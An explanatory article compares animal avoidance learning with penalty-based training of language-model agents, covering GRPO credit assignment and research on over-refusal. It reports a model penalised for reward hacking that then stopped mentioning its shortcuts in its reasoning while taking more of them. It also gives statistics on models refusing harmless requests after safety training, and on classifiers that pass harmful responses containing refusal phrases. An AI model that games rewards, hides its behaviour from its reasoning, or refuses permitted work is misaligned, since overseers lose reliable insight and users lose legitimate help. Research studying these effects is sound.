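Vervliet and Indekeu (2015), in *Low-Cost Avoidance Behaviors are Resistant to Fear Extinction in Humans*, tested response prevention in two experiments with 20 people each. A lamp on a screen turned blue before a shock and yellow when no shock was coming. Participants learned to cancel the shock by clicking a red button, and they gradually rated the blue lamp as less dangerous. The researchers then removed the button and stopped the shocks. The danger ratings jumped at once, then fell over the next 8 or 12 blue lamps as no shock came.

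When the button came back, people started clicking again, less than before but still much more for the blue lamp than for the yellow one. When the researchers removed the button again, people rated the blue lamp as more dangerous than they had just before the button returned. Having the chance to avoid seems to have revived the sense of threat. However, at the end of the blocked trials, before the button came back, people still rated the blue lamp as more dangerous than the yellow one and sweated more when they saw it, so the experiments show avoidance returning when fear had fallen but not disappeared.

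In the second experiment, the button stayed on the screen and the researchers asked people not to click it. Avoidance fell more than it had when the button disappeared. People who can see the button and leave it alone may more easily connect the lack of shocks with not clicking, whereas people who no longer see it might conclude that the rules have changed.

A larger study gives a rate of return. Zuj, Xia and colleagues, in *Negative Reinforcement Rate and Persistent Avoidance Following Response-Prevention Extinction*, trained 99 people to press the space bar when a shape warned of a shock. They then stopped the shocks, blocked the response for a time and finally allowed it again:

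| Phase, all without shocks | Pressed for the danger shape | Pressed for the safe shape |
|---|---|---|
| Before the response was blocked | 58% of trials | 28% of trials |
| After it became available again | 46% | 24% |

Avoidance came back at about four-fifths of its earlier rate, even though people had by then seen the danger shape 28 times without a shock. The blocking may not have caused all of the drop from 58 to 46 per cent, since no comparison group remained free to press throughout, and presses might have declined anyway.

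Pressing the space bar had always cancelled the shock in one group, had worked half the time in another, and had never worked in a third. Zuj and colleagues suggest that avoidance lasted longer where it had been more effective, but the groups did not differ statistically significantly in how far it persisted after the blocking. Participants had been partly instructed that they needed to press to cancel the shock, which may be why some in the third group kept pressing.

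### Why harmless experiences may not be enough

Evidence that nothing bad happened counts for little if the person thinks the danger seldom strikes. Moutoussis and colleagues express the effect of one harmless visit to a feared place with Bayes' rule:

p(safe | no harm) = p(safe) / [p(safe) + p(no harm | dangerous) × p(dangerous)]

Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that a place is safe. If they expect a dangerous place to harm them on half of their visits, one harmless visit raises that estimate to 33 per cent, and five raise it to 89 per cent. If they expect harm on only one visit in a hundred, they need 138 harmless visits to reach 50 per cent. A false belief about a rare danger can therefore survive many harmless visits, even in someone who reasons perfectly.

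Some people don't learn even this much. Moutoussis and colleagues describe a patient they call Susie, who avoided coffee shops because she was afraid that people would mock her clothes. They suggest that someone like her who visits a coffee shop and isn't mocked may decide that she narrowly escaped, and become more afraid. They base this partly on gamblers, who treat a near miss as a sign that a win is close, but they have not yet tested whether fear works the same way.

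Susie found a safer way to get the evidence by standing outside a coffee shop for an hour, where nobody inside could see her, and noting what people wore. Most were dressed casually, and she said this gave her the courage to start going in. Like the beekeepers who learned about the hives they skipped, she could correct her belief without first giving up the avoidance.

### When avoiding is the better bet

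Persistent avoidance may be sensible. Clicking a button takes almost no effort and a shock hurts, so the participants in these experiments had little reason to stop. They could not be sure the shocks had ended for good.

That defence is good for a single choice but weaker for a long series of them. In the earlier example, the diner was right to skip a dish with a 5 per cent chance of being poisonous, because another poisoning would be 100 times as bad as missing the dish once. Let the dish be the sauce, and suppose that a poisonous sauce would cause illness every time, so one taste settles the question. With n dinners ahead, the expected value of trying it once and then acting on the result is

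0.95 × n − 0.05 × 100

This is positive for six or more dinners, so a diner who expects to see the sauce that often should taste it once. A diner who decides at each dinner separately will never taste it.

The result depends on how bad the harm is. If the poisoning would be a million times as bad as missing the sauce, the diner would need more than 52,000 dinners ahead to justify a taste, so avoiding it for life is reasonable. This defence of avoidance fails when the harm is bearable and the choice comes up often. In the hot stove example, a learner that leaves escapes losses of 5 points but gives up 40 points over the next 100 tries, because the gains would have more than covered the losses. The defence also fails when the person could check safely, as Susie did, or when avoidance requires giving up a lot. Vervliet and Indekeu describe research in which hungry rats still went back to a safe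 platform after the shocks had stopped and their fear had gone, even though staying there meant giving up food.

An avoidance that takes little effort can still do harm if the learner has blamed the wrong thing. A diner who was made ill by olives but blames the sauce will keep eating the olives and eventually fall ill again. Because the second illness comes without the sauce, it is the one piece of evidence against the mistake that the diner can still get while avoiding the sauce. But if bad olives cause illness at one dinner in twenty, it will take twenty dinners on average to arrive, and the diner may then decide that the sauce caused the first illness and something else caused the second.

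## Whether the animal findings apply to agents trained by penalties

A language-model agent in training attempts the same task several times from the same starting point, and a training program compares the results. A person who falls ill after dinner cannot repeat the meal with small changes in this way. Some of the animal findings still apply to agents despite this difference, and others do not.

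### How one score reaches every step

Many trainers use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give its central formula:

adjustment = (score of the rollout − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group's scores

The program then changes the model to make everything it did in a rollout more likely if the adjustment is positive and less likely if the adjustment is negative. The same adjustment applies to every word the model wrote in that rollout, including its reasoning.

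Take the agent from the start, which had to free up disk space on a company's server. Suppose it makes eight attempts. In one of them it runs a clean-up command that deletes customer data, and it gets a score of −1. The other seven score 0. The average is −0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the adjustments are

punished rollout: (−1 + 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ −2.65

each other rollout: (0 + 0.125) / 0.33 ≈ +0.38

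Suppose the agent opened a configuration file, which did no harm, in the punished rollout and in three of the others. If the pushes on the same step add up, opening the file gets a total push of −2.65 + 3 × 0.38, or about −1.5. The clean-up command, which occurred only in the punished rollout, gets −2.65. After one penalty, the harmless step is therefore discouraged more than half as strongly as the harmful one.

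Adding up the pushes is a simplification, because the agent's wording and circumstances differ slightly each time it opens the file. The −1.5 gives only the direction and relative size of a push. How far the model moves depends on settings that trainers usually keep small, and Tan and colleagues' version, like most, limits how much one update can change the probability of a step. A single penalty should therefore change an agent's behavior much less than a single illness changed Seligman's.

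### What repetition corrects

The push of −1.5 was due to chance. If opening the file has nothing to do with the penalty and happens in half of all rollouts, the punished rollout is equally likely to include that step or not. When it doesn't, the four rollouts that contain the step each get +0.38 and the step gains about 1.5, so the expected push across both cases is zero.

These errors cancel slowly. Each penalty randomly adds 1.5 to the harmless step's blame or subtracts 1.5 from it, so the typical size of the total error grows with the square root of the number of penalties, while the blame on the real cause grows in proportion to that number. The table assumes that every group matches the one above, where one of the eight rollouts is harmful and the harmless step appears in four.

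| Penalties so far | Push on the harmful command | Typical push on the unrelated step | Harmless step's push relative to the harmful one's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.6 | ±1.5 | 57% |
| 25 | −66 | ±7.6 | 11% |
| 100 | −265 | ±15 | 6% |
| 10,000 | −26,458 | ±151 | 0.6% |

The relevant quantity is the number of penalties, which can be small even in a huge training run. If one rollout in a thousand receives a penalty, more than 99 per cent of groups of eight rollouts contain none. When all eight rollouts in a group score the same, the method makes no adjustment.

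Penalties can also become scarce because training works. As the agent gives up the harmful command, it gets fewer penalties, and training stops producing the comparisons that would have shown that the configuration file didn't cause them.

Repeated penalties do not stop a step from being blamed if it usually accompanies the harmful one. Suppose the agent always opens the configuration file before it runs the clean-up command, and also opens it in three of the seven other rollouts. The push on opening the file is then −1.5 in every group, and totals −150 after 100 penalties. The diner who always eats the sauce with the olives has the same difficulty. The agent is slightly better off because it sometimes opens the file without running the command, so opening the file gets less blame than running the command.

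### Where the three views fit

These comparisons with animals are inferences from the arithmetic and apply to the plain form of the method. Some of the conclusions change when trainers alter the method.

**Causal inference.** The group comparison is a rough count of contingency. When a penalty is −1 and everything else scores 0, the net push on a step works out as

net push = −(n₁ × n₀ / n) × contingency / standard deviation

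where n₁ is the number of rollouts with the step, n₀ the number without it and n the total. In the example, one in four attempts with the file brought a penalty and none of the four without it did, so the contingency in that group was 0.25. Multiplying by 4 × 4 / 8 and dividing by 0.33 gives the 1.5 again. A step that appears in all eight rollouts gets a net push of zero, because there is nothing to compare it with.

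The training program uses arithmetic to identify which steps lead to penalties, which most players of the planets game failed to work out by observation. The arithmetic doesn't explain why a step might be harmful, and it can be wrong when the sample is small or when steps tend to occur together.

The plain method adjusts the first step of a rollout as much as the last step before the penalty, so it doesn't discourage an agent's most recent actions more than its earlier ones.

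The bias towards recent steps returns if trainers discount the final score. *Learning from Environmental Feedback* (Huo, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes a family of methods that calculate a separate value for each step, shrinking the final score by a constant fraction for every step back. If 95 per cent is kept at each step, the first step in a 50-step rollout receives 8 per cent of the weight of the last. The eligibility trace decays in the same way, so discounting should produce the same mistake of blaming a late, harmless step more than the earlier step that caused the penalty.

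**Prior expectation.** The formula does not penalize a step more for being unfamiliar. Among harmless steps that each appear in only one of the eight rollouts, one in eight falls in the punished rollout and gets −2.65, while the rest get +0.38, so the average is zero. But the large errors land on unusual steps, because a common step would also get some positive pushes from other rollouts. An unusual step also turns up less often afterwards, so its error takes longer to correct.

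The model may already have expectations from pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learns from a vast amount of text. A model trained on many warnings about deleting files, for example, may seldom delete one without checking. This affects which actions it tries, and perhaps how widely the effect of a penalty for one step spreads to similar steps, but it does not change the adjustment.

### Severe penalties and rare ones

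In rats and pigeons, a stronger shock suppresses behaviour more. In the example with eight rollouts, however, changing the penalty from −1 to −100 would have no effect, because the standard deviation would also grow a hundredfold and the punished rollout would still get −2.65.

A severe penalty does change what the agent learns from the rest of the group. Suppose four of the other rollouts complete the task and score 1, and three fail harmlessly and score 0:

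| Outcome | Adjustment if the penalty is −1 | Adjustment if it is −100 |
|---|---|---|
| Task completed | +0.90 | +0.39 |
| Harmless failure | −0.54 | +0.36 |
| Penalty | −1.98 | −2.65 |

With the severe penalty, the program reinforces an agent that does nothing useful but stays out of trouble almost as strongly as one that does the job. Trainers who want to prevent a rare disaster could therefore teach general inactivity, much as the rats pressed less for food whether or not their presses caused the shocks.

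A penalty also has more effect per event when it is rare. If one rollout in eight is penalized, it gets an advantage of −2.65, but if four are, each gets only −1. Rare sugar also had more effect per event on Burke's mice, but for a different reason. The mice learned more after a longer wait, whereas the effect here depends only on the other rollouts in the same group.

### Steps that training has made rare

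An agent that has learned to avoid a step seldom tries it again, so the hot stove effect should apply. Suppose accidental blame cuts the chance that an agent opens a configuration file from 50 per cent per rollout to 1 per cent. In groups of eight rollouts, the step would then appear in about one group in 13, instead of nearly every group.

If opening the file is useful, training should eventually restore that behaviour, because rollouts that include it will score better. In the simplest model, where the agent chooses between two options with probabilities p and 1 − p, the speed of recovery is proportional to p(1 − p). Recovery is therefore about 25 times slower when p is 1 per cent than when it is 50 per cent.

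Two things weaken the effect. The model chooses partly at random, so it still takes the suppressed step occasionally, whereas Solomon's dogs jumped almost every time. Trainers also commonly add a term that penalises the model for drifting far from its original behaviour, which pulls a suppressed step back towards its old frequency even without a reward for taking it. The animals in the earlier experiments had nothing similar, except perhaps forgetting.

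### A network that waited in the corner

The best-known claim of animal-like superstition in a trained network predates language-model agents. Bontrager, Khalifa and colleagues (2019), in *"Superstition" in the Network*, trained game-playing networks on Invest, a small game with coins and three bankers. A player who touches a banker loses some points at once and gets more back later:

| Banker | Cost | Repayment | Delay |
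|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 ticks of the game clock |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 ticks |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 ticks |

The best strategy is to invest with all three bankers as often as possible. Early in training, the networks bumped into every banker by accident and scored fairly well. Then they learned to avoid the bankers, first Blue, then Red and finally Green, and their score fell.

Here the networks avoided something profitable because its cost came immediately and its benefit came late. The order in which they gave up the bankers matches the delays exactly but not the costs, since they gave up Blue first even though Red was the most expensive. Three bankers are a very small sample, but the pattern fits the view that learners assign credit mainly to what is close in time.

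All five networks later went back to Green, but they also picked up an odd habit. After investing, each ran to the far right of the board, waited in a corner until the banker returned, then ran back to invest again. Some always used the top corner and others the bottom one. Waiting next to the banker would have been quicker. Bontrager and colleagues suggest that a network first wandered to the corner by chance, got its points while standing there, and had little reason to stop. They compare this with Skinner's pigeons.

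The comparison may fit better than they intended, because it is open to the same objection that Staddon and Simmelhag raised against Skinner. If the habit had arisen by accident, the networks should have gone to different places, but all five went to the right-hand side. Bontrager and colleagues also noticed that the run took about as long as the repayment. Running to the corner may have let the network predict when its points would arrive, which would make the habit clumsy but not arbitrary.

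These networks also did not learn by comparing whole attempts. Their algorithm, A2C, updated them after every few steps of play, using a learned prediction in place of all later rewards. This favours actions close to the reward. The experiment is evidence that an artificial learner can form a pointless habit around a late outcome. It is much weaker evidence about agents trained on group averages, and it provides no evidence on whether a late penalty makes them avoid something harmless.

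### How far to trust the comparison

One reason to apply the animal findings to AI agents is that both animals and agents must work out which of their actions led to a punishment that comes late or rarely.

Brains and AI agents may also be similar in design. Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience* describes how Steve Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, divides the brain into two systems. A learning subsystem learns during an animal's lifetime, somewhat like a neural network whose weights start out random. A steering subsystem, mostly hardwired, supplies the goals and reward signals that shape the learning. If Byrnes is right, findings about the learning subsystem might carry over to AI agents.

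The same division is also a reason for caution. Taste aversion depends heavily on what evolution built in, such as the readiness of day-old rat pups to connect tastes with illness. In an AI agent, a scoring program written by people takes the place of the animal's steering subsystem. That program includes no information about which steps tend to cause which harms unless the trainers put it there.

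Another difference is that agents can learn from many more failures than animals can. A rat may not survive a second poisoning, whereas an agent can fail thousands of times in a simulated server without lasting damage. The table above shows how much the extra failures help.

Trainers can also, in principle, restart an agent from the moment before a suspicious step, try both the step and an alternative, and see which ends better. Zhang proves that the average difference between such paired runs is an unbiased measure of what the step contributed, provided everything else about the situation is the same.

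Without such restarts, logs may not even show whether a step helped or hurt. Zhang's proof is roughly this. Suppose an agent uses tool A whenever a hidden setting on the server is on and tool B whenever it is off, and every attempt succeeds. It could be that A always works and B works only when the setting is off, or that B always works and A works only when the setting is on. The logs look identical in both cases, however many there are, so the only way to tell is to try the other tool.

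Giving the model the same text again does not fully restart a run, because it doesn't restore the server or even the model's exact internal state. Zhang warns that these differences add noise to the comparison. If an agent has emailed a real customer, the run can't be restarted from before the email at all.

The differences between animals and agents in sample size and restarts also shrink when penalties are rare. A company may run ten million rollouts and see a particular disaster in only 20 of them. The agent then has 20 examples of that disaster to learn from, so its situation is closer to a rat's than it would seem from the total, especially if the 20 cases happened in similar circumstances. The animal findings on contingency and missing comparisons seem to apply best to agents, and those on taste and novelty least. How well the recency findings apply depends on the discounting trainers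 use.

### Useful steps in failed rollouts

A failed attempt usually includes some useful actions, and Huo and colleagues point out that a single final score can wrongly suppress them. It can also wrongly reinforce redundant actions in successful attempts. They present this as a consequence of the method and did not count how many useful actions an agent lost. The evidence that it matters comes mostly from what happens when researchers divide credit among actions more carefully.

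Several of the 2026 methods use hindsight. Once a rollout has ended, they ask how much more likely a step is among attempts that end this way than among attempts in general:

hindsight ratio = p(step | situation, outcome) / p(step | situation)

A ratio above 1 for success means the step tends to precede success, so it deserves extra credit. The retrospective model of mouse learning makes much the same comparison, between how often a tone precedes sugar and how often the tone sounds overall. Arumugam and colleagues had shown that the average logarithm of such a ratio over outcomes measures how much information a step provides about the final score, given everything that came before it.

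The numerator of the ratio is hard to estimate. Tan and colleagues use the model itself to estimate it. They tell the model that the attempt succeeded, measure the probability it now assigns to each step it took, and compare each step with the average for that rollout. These probabilities depend on what the model has learned about the world, so its prior expectations now influence which steps get credit, as they do for the diner who suspects the new dish.

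Zhu, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *GraphHCA*, avoid asking the model anything. They pool all the rollouts for a task into one map, in which identical situations share a point, and estimate the chance of eventual success from each point. A step's credit is the change in the logarithm of that chance. Suppose an agent has a 50 per cent chance of success, finds the right folder, which raises it to 80 per cent, and then runs a command that cuts it to 10 per cent:

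finding the folder: log(0.8 / 0.5) ≈ +0.47

running the command: log(0.1 / 0.8) ≈ −2.08

If the attempt failed, the plain method would blame both steps equally. Zhu and colleagues' method gives the useful step credit anyway, because other attempts that passed through the same folder succeeded. It then rescales this credit and adds it to the usual adjustment for the whole attempt, so the useful step may still receive some net blame.

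This method works only where situations recur across rollouts. If only one rollout passes through a situation, its step there gets no separate credit, only the same adjustment as every other step in the rollout. A rare penalty is likely to arise in such a situation.

In *Self-Credit*, Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026) have the agent write summaries of its work that cite the earlier steps it considers important. They match those steps across attempts at the same question. A step cited only in successful attempts gets extra credit, and one cited in at least two failed attempts and no successful ones gets extra blame. A step cited in both kinds of attempt gets neither. They reduce the extra blame as training goes on to leave the agent more room to explore, which is a sensible precaution against the hot stove effect.

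All of these methods beat uniform credit in their own tests:

| Method | Task | Uniform credit | Reassigned credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | ALFWorld, simulated household chores | 77.6% | 91.4% |
| Tan and colleagues | WebShop, simulated online shopping | 66.1% | 73.8% |
| Huo and colleagues | ALFWorld | 83.3% | 96.0% |
| Huo and colleagues | WebShop | 75.0% | 78.9% |

Zhu and colleagues report a gain of up to 24.6 percentage points over uniform credit on ALFWorld. Yin and colleagues' method beat the best rival method by 8.5 points on 83 difficult search questions, which is only about seven more correct answers.

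The WebShop results deserve less trust than the ALFWorld ones. Both teams in the table used the same 7-billion-parameter model, yet their scores for uniform credit differ by nearly nine points, which is more than either team's improvement. Tan and colleagues reached 73.8 per cent with hindsight, less than the 75.0 per cent Huo and colleagues list without it. On ALFWorld the gap between the two kinds of training is wide enough that such differences would not erase it.

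Better success rates also do not show that the methods spared useful steps in failed attempts from blame. Tan and colleagues multiply each step's hindsight ratio by the final score. Where failure scores zero, the result is zero for every step of a failed attempt, so their method changes how credit for success is divided but not how blame for failure is. In Yin and colleagues' method, a step in a failed attempt gets at least as much blame as it would under uniform credit. Of these methods, the map of situations does the most for useful steps in failed attempts.

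None of the teams checked which harmless steps their agents had stopped taking. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework that might help. Called Trait Selection Decomposition, it is meant to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper focuses mainly on undesirable traits that spread, but researchers could use a similar approach to study useful habits that disappear.

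### A penalty that reached the reasoning

A penalty can also fall on the wrong behavior because of what the scoring program can see. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it to learn what a model is doing. Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that Google penalized a model for reward hacking, which means getting a good score without properly doing the task. The penalty was meant for the model's work but accidentally applied to its written reasoning as well.

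Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that the model's open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often it used words related to hacking, fell by 61 per cent over the course of training. Signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26 per cent over the same period, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

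If the signs in the solutions track the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The model's reasoning didn't mention about 46 of those 126, up from about 11 of the original 100, so anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have thought it was improving.

The group comparison could cause this, though Google has not said that its training worked this way. Eight rollouts might all take the same shortcut, with four mentioning it in their reasoning. If the scoring program catches only those four, they get −1 each and the other four get +1 each. The penalty then depends only on whether a rollout mentions the shortcut, since all eight take it. If the program can't read the reasoning, all eight score the same and the model learns nothing from them.

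In the terms used for animals, mentioning the shortcut was a harmless behaviour that accompanied the harmful one and was punished in its place. The contingency was real, since saying less did reduce the penalty, but the trainers had attached the punishment to the wrong behaviour. More penalties would not have corrected this and would probably have made it worse.

The run was small and not part of any production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was hidden from the penalty, and there the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is fairly strong evidence that the penalty caused the silence. The evidence that it also caused the 26 per cent rise is weaker, because models often take more shortcuts as training goes on and the published comparison covers only what the model wrote. Dragan and Popa give the episode as an example of why Google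 does not penalise its models' written reasoning.

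## Refusal of harmless requests after safety training

Nobody in those experiments counted the harmless steps that agents gave up. Researchers have made similar counts for language models that learn to refuse requests, which makes over-refusal the best-measured false avoidance in AI. They can send a model the same harmless requests before and after safety training and count the refusals. They can also read every example the model learned from, which they can't do with a rat or a person.

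### Requests with the harm taken out

Xue and colleagues tested whether models learn to refuse the harmless wording in harmful requests. They used GPT-4o to remove the harmful part of each training request. A request for steps to break into an office filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open the cabinet and retrieve documents legally. They call these harmless remainders refusal triggers.

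They started with a version of Llama 3 that had already been modified to refuse very little. They fine-tuned it on harmful requests paired with refusals, either alone or together with harmless requests from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions with ordinary answers. They also reworded the triggers to be less and less like the original. The loosest version left out the filing cabinet and was only about obtaining documents safely from an office.

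| Harmless request | Refused before training | After refusals alone | After refusals and general harmless examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 3.6% | 100% | 71% |
| Paraphrase | 3.2% | 100% | 71% |
| One detail dropped | 3.2% | 99.6% | 64% |
| Several details dropped | 2.0% | 96% | 45% |

The 100 per cent figure is weak evidence that the model learned anything about filing cabinets, because a model trained only on refusals can fit its training perfectly by refusing everything. The last column is better evidence, because that model was also trained on many requests it should answer. It still refused most of the triggers, and it refused fewer as the wording became less like the original, much as cancer patients' aversions spread to foods that resembled the one they blamed.

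Some of the decline may have nothing to do with training, since a vaguer request can also sound less suspicious. Before training, Llama 2, for which Xue and colleagues used a slightly different method, refused 22 per cent of the triggers and 3 per cent of the loosest rewordings. After training with general examples, it refused 67 and 32 per cent. Part of the gap between them therefore existed before training.

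### Why 248 examples can beat 22,000

If harmless wording has come to signal refusal, harmless examples should help only if they contain that wording. A model of conditioning that the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972 shows why. In their model, all the cues present on a trial share one prediction:

change in a cue's strength = α × (outcome − total strength of all cues present)

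Let the outcome be 1 if the training example pairs the request with a refusal and 0 if it pairs it with an answer. Suppose every harmful request has three cues of equal prominence: general wording such as "can you help me", specific harmless wording such as "filing cabinet", and the harmful part. After long training, their strengths settle at these values:

| Cue | Refusals alone | General harmless examples added | Matched harmless examples added |
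|---|---|---|---|
| General wording | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Specific harmless wording | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Harmful part | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1 |
| Request without the harmful part | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

General harmless examples remove the link between "can you help me" and refusal. They never mention a filing cabinet, so the link between the cabinet and refusal stays at a strength of a half, however many examples the trainer adds. Answered examples that mention the cabinet remove the link for both kinds of harmless wording, leaving only the harmful part to account for every refusal. Real language models are far more complicated, but this simple case shows why the content of the harmless examples can matter more than their number.

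Xue and colleagues found a difference of this kind. They turned the triggers into 248 harmless training examples and compared them with about 22,000 from Alpaca. The figures below are for Llama 3:

| Test | Before training | With 22,000 general examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Database programming questions refused | 0.8% | 99% | 5% |
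| General chat requests refused | 5% | 57% | 21% |
| Difficult harmless requests that sound harmful refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests answered | 86% | 1.4% | 8% |

The matched examples did much better on every harmless test, but refusal still stayed above its starting level on all of them in these results. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusal below that level. The model also answered 8 per cent of harmful requests instead of 1.4 per cent. Examples built from looser rewordings of the triggers reduced this to about 4 per cent but raised refusals of chat requests to between 55 and 60 per cent.

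The 96 per cent refusal rate for mathematics is probably not typical of training with general examples. A version of Qwen2.5 in the same experiment refused 30 per cent of the same questions. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, also fine-tuned a Llama model on Alpaca examples and refusals. It answered 57 per cent of grade-school mathematics questions correctly, so it refused at most 43 per cent, though it saw eight worked solutions before each question, which may have made a refusal less likely. The advantage of matched examples appears across Xue and colleagues' models and training methods, but its size depends heavily on the set-up.

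### How far this resembles learned safety

Matched examples have some of the same effect as the harmless drinks in experiments on learned safety, which made animals less likely to associate a taste with later illness. They also have a similar drawback. The diner overlooked the familiar olives, and a model trained on matched examples answers harmful requests somewhat more often.

The rat experiments and the language model training differ in the order of events and in what the learner experiences. Kalat and Rozin's rats had their harmless drink first and fell ill afterwards, whereas Xue and colleagues mixed answers and refusals in the same training. Their method is closer to teaching a rat that a tone is safe by itself and dangerous only together with a light. The rats also had to learn from hours in which nothing happened. The language model gets a written answer to copy, with no wait, and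 it suffers nothing when it answers a harmful request. It learns which response goes with which words, and it can do that without learning that anything is safe.

### Requests that are already alike

Developers have tried adding harmless examples that merely sound harmful, with less success. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, explain why refusal spreads to such requests. One of their examples is "How to kill a python process", which is about stopping a computer program. When training raises the probability of refusing a request x, the probability of refusing another request x′ changes roughly in proportion to their similarity:

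change in p(refusal | x′) ∝ K(x′, x)

Here K measures how much training the model on one request changes its response to another. Suppose K is 0.6 between a toxic request and one that only sounds toxic, and 0.1 between the toxic request and an ordinary one. Each step of training the model to refuse the toxic request then changes its response to the toxic-sounding request six times as much as its response to the ordinary one.

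Lu and colleagues measured K with 25 requests of each kind. The similarity between toxic and toxic-sounding requests was high and hardly changed during refusal training, so more training could not separate them. As training continued, the models refused more of both. Two of the three models eventually gave safe responses to over 90 per cent of toxic requests, but they also refused more than 20 per cent of the toxic-sounding ones. For part of the training, the smallest model had about a 10 per cent probability of refusing even a question about how hurricanes form.

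These results favour the view that prior expectations guide blame. Because of its pretraining, the model already treats the two kinds of request as alike, so refusal of one spreads to the other. This expectation is about which requests belong together, though, whereas a rat's readiness to blame tastes for illness reflects an expectation about which cue is likely to have caused harm.

Lu and colleagues therefore added a stage before refusal training. They took 250 toxic-sounding requests and 500 toxic ones, and adjusted the model so that its internal activity differed more between the two groups. They also tried simply adding the same 250 toxic-sounding requests, with helpful answers, to the usual training. The table gives results on a separate set of 1,319 toxic-sounding requests:

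| Training | Llama 3: harmless requests answered | Llama 3: safe responses to harmful requests | Qwen2.5-7B: harmless requests answered | Qwen2.5-7B: safe responses to harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and general examples | 59% | 93% | 34% | 95% |
| With 250 toxic-sounding examples added | 59% | 91% | 53% | 95% |
| With the two groups separated first | 85% | 91% | 71% | 94% |

The separation stage slightly worsened performance on other tasks. Llama's score on one set of science questions fell from 45 to 39 per cent, and a judge model chose its general answers over those of the ordinarily trained model in 46 per cent of comparisons, where 50 per cent would mean no difference.

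Adding 250 harmless examples did not help Llama here, although 248 helped a great deal in Xue and colleagues' study. The likely reason is that Xue and colleagues made their examples from the requests the model was learning to refuse, while Lu and colleagues took theirs from a separate test. An example about killing a computer process does little to teach a model that the words "filing cabinet" are harmless. But the two teams also used different models and tests, so this explanation needs to be tested with a direct comparison.

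### The part played by the refusal sentence

What the model learns to write also affects how widely it refuses. A typical refusal opens with a stock sentence, such as an apology and a statement that the model can't help, and then gives a reason. Kim and Kim separated the two. They fine-tuned models on the same 256 harmful requests and 1,024 general examples, and changed only the responses to the harmful requests. For Llama 3.1 they found:

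| Response to harmful requests in training | Toxic-sounding requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then a reason | 39% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 2% |
| A reason, then the stock refusal | 60% | 4% |
| A reason only | 71% | 6% |
| A reason that names the requested act | 80% | 5% |

Kim and Kim argue that a stock opening encourages the model to rely on superficial cues. The same few words fit every harmful request, so the model can learn to produce them whenever a request contains a word like "shoot". The model has to use more of the request's content to write, for example, that counterfeiting money is illegal.

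Even an opening that isn't a refusal can make a model refuse more harmless requests. When Kim and Kim put "Thank you for asking!" in front of every reason, the model answered only 44 per cent of toxic-sounding requests, compared with 71 per cent without the thanks. With fifteen different wordings of the stock refusal, the model answered 55 per cent, more than it did with a single wording. Repetition of the opening therefore seems to matter as well as its meaning.

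In their most direct test, Kim and Kim chose the cue themselves. They took five words (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot) and trained five models, each with a stock refusal only on harmful requests that contained one of the words. All other harmful requests got a reason alone. Each model then answered fewer harmless requests containing its own word than a model trained only on reasons did:

| Word paired with the stock refusal | Answered by the reasons-only model | Answered by the model trained on that word | Answered by the other four models |
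|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 80% | 70% | 80–86% |
| Kill | 82% | 76% | 80–86% |
| Money | 60% | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 64% | 52% | 64–70% |
| Shoot | 88% | 72% | 88–90% |

The drop for "money" looks the largest, but most of it also occurred in models where the stock refusal accompanied a different word. With only 50 test requests per word, a difference of a few points means little on its own. But the results for all five words moved in the predicted direction, and here the experimenters controlled which word went with the refusal. All five words already sound risky, so the experiment doesn't show whether a neutral word would lead to refusals as easily.

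### When a refusal phrase looks like proof of safety

Stock refusals can also mislead safety classifiers, the separate models that many developers use to check requests and responses for harmful content. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) examined a widely used training dataset for these classifiers. Its 21,286 responses to harmful requests included 10,651 refusals, all labeled harmless.

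This training data contains no harmful responses with a refusal phrase, so a classifier can learn to treat any response with such a phrase as safe. Feng and colleagues tested nine classifiers and found that adding a refusal phrase sometimes caused many of them to pass harmful responses. Two classifiers trained on more varied safe responses were much less affected. This supports the explanation, although those two also differed from the others in ways besides their training data.

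This is the opposite mistake from over-refusal, since the classifier misses harmful content. Both mistakes arise because two features nearly always occur together in training, leaving the learner with few or no examples that separate them. Feng and colleagues reduced the problem without retraining by switching off a small share of each classifier's internal components. On one test, this cut failures by an average of about 79 per cent across seven classifiers, with almost no loss of accuracy on ordinary harmful content.

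### False avoidance without delay or rarity

Over-refusal is a poor test of what late or rare punishment does. In fine-tuning, the refusal immediately follows the harmful request every time, unlike a penalty that arrives at the end of a long rollout and applies to every step. Models still learn to refuse in response to harmless wording, so false avoidance can arise without delayed or sparse punishment.

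A version with reinforcement learning leads to the same conclusion. Xue and colleagues scored each of the model's responses, which is closer to punishment than having it copy refusals. With general harmless examples, the model's refusal rate on one set of harmless requests resembling harmful ones rose from 10 to 67 per cent. With matched examples, it rose only to 18 per cent. The model refused no mathematics questions with either set of examples. This may be because the method also penalises drift from the model's original behaviour, which would protect requests that have little to do with harm. Matched examples weakened refusal of harmful requests more here, and in one test the model answered 25 per cent of them, compared with 8 per cent with general examples.

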